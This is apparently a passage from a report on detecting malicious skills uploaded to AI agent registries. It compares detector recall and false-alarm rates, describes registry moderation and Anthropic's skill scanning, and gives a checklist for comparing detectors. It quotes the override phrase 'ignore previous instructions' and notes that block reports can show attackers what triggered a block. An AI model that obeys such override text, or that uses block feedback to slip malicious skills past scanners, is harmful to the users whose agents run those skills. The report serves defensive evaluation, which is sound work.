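When a skill has a plausible purpose but its documentation doesn't mention a login token or network connection it uses, a request for documentation is a suitable response. Most such omissions are probably innocent, and fixing them gives users better information.

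### Why a second filter can undo high recall

A registry can reduce the number of reviews by giving flagged skills to a second, more precise detector and keeping only the flags it confirms. But the second detector cannot restore a skill that the first one missed, and it may dismiss attacks that the first one caught:

combined recall = first detector's recall × share of its correct flags that the second detector confirms

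This is why recall fell to 71.8% when GPT-5.5 filtered SkillScreen's flags on unseen families. GPT-5.5 alone had a recall of 72.1%, so even a perfect first detector could not have raised combined recall above that. For the registry with 500 uploads a day, the filter would reduce daily flags from 109 to about seven, but the registry would miss about ten malicious skills a week. On unseen sources, it would miss about 20 a week.

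GPT-5.5 would be more useful for deciding which skills to review first. Reviewers could start with the seven or so skills that both detectors flagged, more than half of which would be malicious. The other 102 flagged skills would include one or two more malicious ones, and the registry could hold all 102 until someone had read them. Reviewers would do the same number of reviews but find most attacks sooner.

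A second stage does not have to lose many attacks. Hou and Yang tested SkillSieve on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills, and their published rates imply these results after each stage:

| Stage | Malicious skills still flagged | Harmless skills still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 55 | 106 |
| Four questions for a language model | 55 | 28 |
| Jury of three models | 52 | 5 |

The four questions removed 78 false alarms without dismissing any attacks. The jury removed 23 more but also dismissed three attacks. When the jury could not agree, the system held the skill for human review.

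The first stage has perfect recall partly because Hou and Yang set its threshold at 0.3 after finding that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the same benchmark scored 0.35. A higher threshold would have improved F1 but lost malicious skills before the language model could examine them. New attacks could score below 0.3. Even if they resemble the benchmark's attacks, zero misses among 55 skills is consistent with a true miss rate of about 5%. If 1% of uploads were malicious, the complete system's precision would be about 39%, compared with 91.2% in the test.

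### What operators do with flags

In February 2026, ClawHub based its decisions directly on VirusTotal's language-model analysis. OpenClaw announced that the registry would approve skills with a benign verdict, keep suspicious ones available with a warning, and block malicious ones. OpenClaw expected some false positives and invited skill authors to report them.

ClawHub's later rules separate a skill's power from the response it calls for. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, each skill receives a risk level of low, medium or high, based on how much it could affect if someone used it as intended. It also receives an audit status:

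- Pass means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk.
- Review means that users should read the findings before installing, although the skill may be legitimate.
- Warn means that the audit found a high-impact concern and users should take extra care.
- Malicious means that users should not install the skill.

For example, a tool that publishes posts through a user's account might have a medium risk level and a Review status even if it works exactly as described. Findings from Tencent's scanner contribute to the audit but cannot block a skill by themselves. The same was already true of SkillSpector's findings in May.

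Without that restriction, SkillSpector's advisories would have removed nearly half of the registry in May, but only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict.

For severe findings, ClawHub can hide a skill or put its publisher on hold until someone reviews the case. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can lift a hold after confirming a false positive. An author whose version is blocked can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. This is fair to honest authors, but it also lets attackers find out which parts of a skill triggered the block.

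Anthropic scans skills and plugins (packages that can contain several skills) when someone uploads or edits them in an organisation with an Enterprise plan. Its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes three results. A pass lets the skill install normally. A warning means Claude could not fully verify the skill, and users must acknowledge a caution banner before using it. A fail blocks the skill because the scan detected malicious content.

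Owners and certain other administrators can override a warning or a block by selecting "Allow anyway", an option that Anthropic is introducing gradually. The override covers only that version of the skill, so a later malicious update gets a new scan. It also removes the banner for everyone with access to the skill, so one administrator's mistake could affect the whole organisation.

The scan is on by default for Enterprise organisations that did not choose a setting before 2 October 2026. It does not cover skills already in the organisation when scanning began or skills that users create with Claude. Anthropic states that a pass does not guarantee safety and that the scan will not catch unintended behaviour that is not malicious. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Enterprise plans require at least 20 seats, so smaller companies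 have to review third-party skills themselves. Anthropic's page gives no error rates, so customers cannot tell how many blocks to expect or how often an override would be right.

### A small test by a user

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports the results of running SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at the company Workloft. The scan used only static analysis, without a language model, and produced 276 findings of high or critical severity. Alfred and Bob read all of them and found nothing malicious. Seven findings identified real weaknesses, and the other 269 (97.5%) were false alarms. Some false alarms came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to teach an agent to resist such commands.

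The 97.5% is a share of findings, and one skill can have many findings. Of the 107 harmless items, 41 (38%) had at least one serious finding and would have been blocked, which is the more useful figure for an installation check. The check also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the testers had written. If those rates held where 1% of skills were malicious, about 2% of blocked skills would be malicious. The testers sensibly concluded that a person should examine each blocked skill before rejecting it.

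The threshold also mattered here. SkillSpector's default rule, which fails a skill only if its total risk score is above 50, would have passed four of the ten malicious skills. Ten is a very small sample, and attacks written for a test may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

A benchmark on the security site ramimac.me suggests that many false alarms correctly describe what a skill does. An AI agent examined the five skills that each of eight scanners rated most severely, 40 results in all, and found none malicious. In 31 cases the scanner had correctly identified a risky pattern that served a legitimate purpose, and in nine it had misread harmless content. Those 31 results could be useful as advice about a skill's authority, but they would be poor grounds for blocking the skill.

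### A checklist for comparing detectors

Anyone comparing two detectors for a registry should:

- Test both on the same skills, with the same files and the same definition of "risky".
- Choose each threshold on separate validation data, and fix it before scoring the test skills.
- Compare false-positive rates at the same recall, including the recall the registry actually needs.
- Include harmless skills from real uploads. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that the scanner SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 generated harmless skills, but the same scanner flagged 49.9% of harmless skills in MaliciousSkillBench's unseen-source test.
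- Give a confidence interval for the difference between the detectors, calculated on the same skills. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, and even SkillFortify's zero false alarms in 270 are consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4%.
- Report results for each source as well as the total, and an average that counts every source equally, as Yu and colleagues do.
- Convert the error rates into flags per day, correct flags per day and missed attacks at the registry's own base rate.
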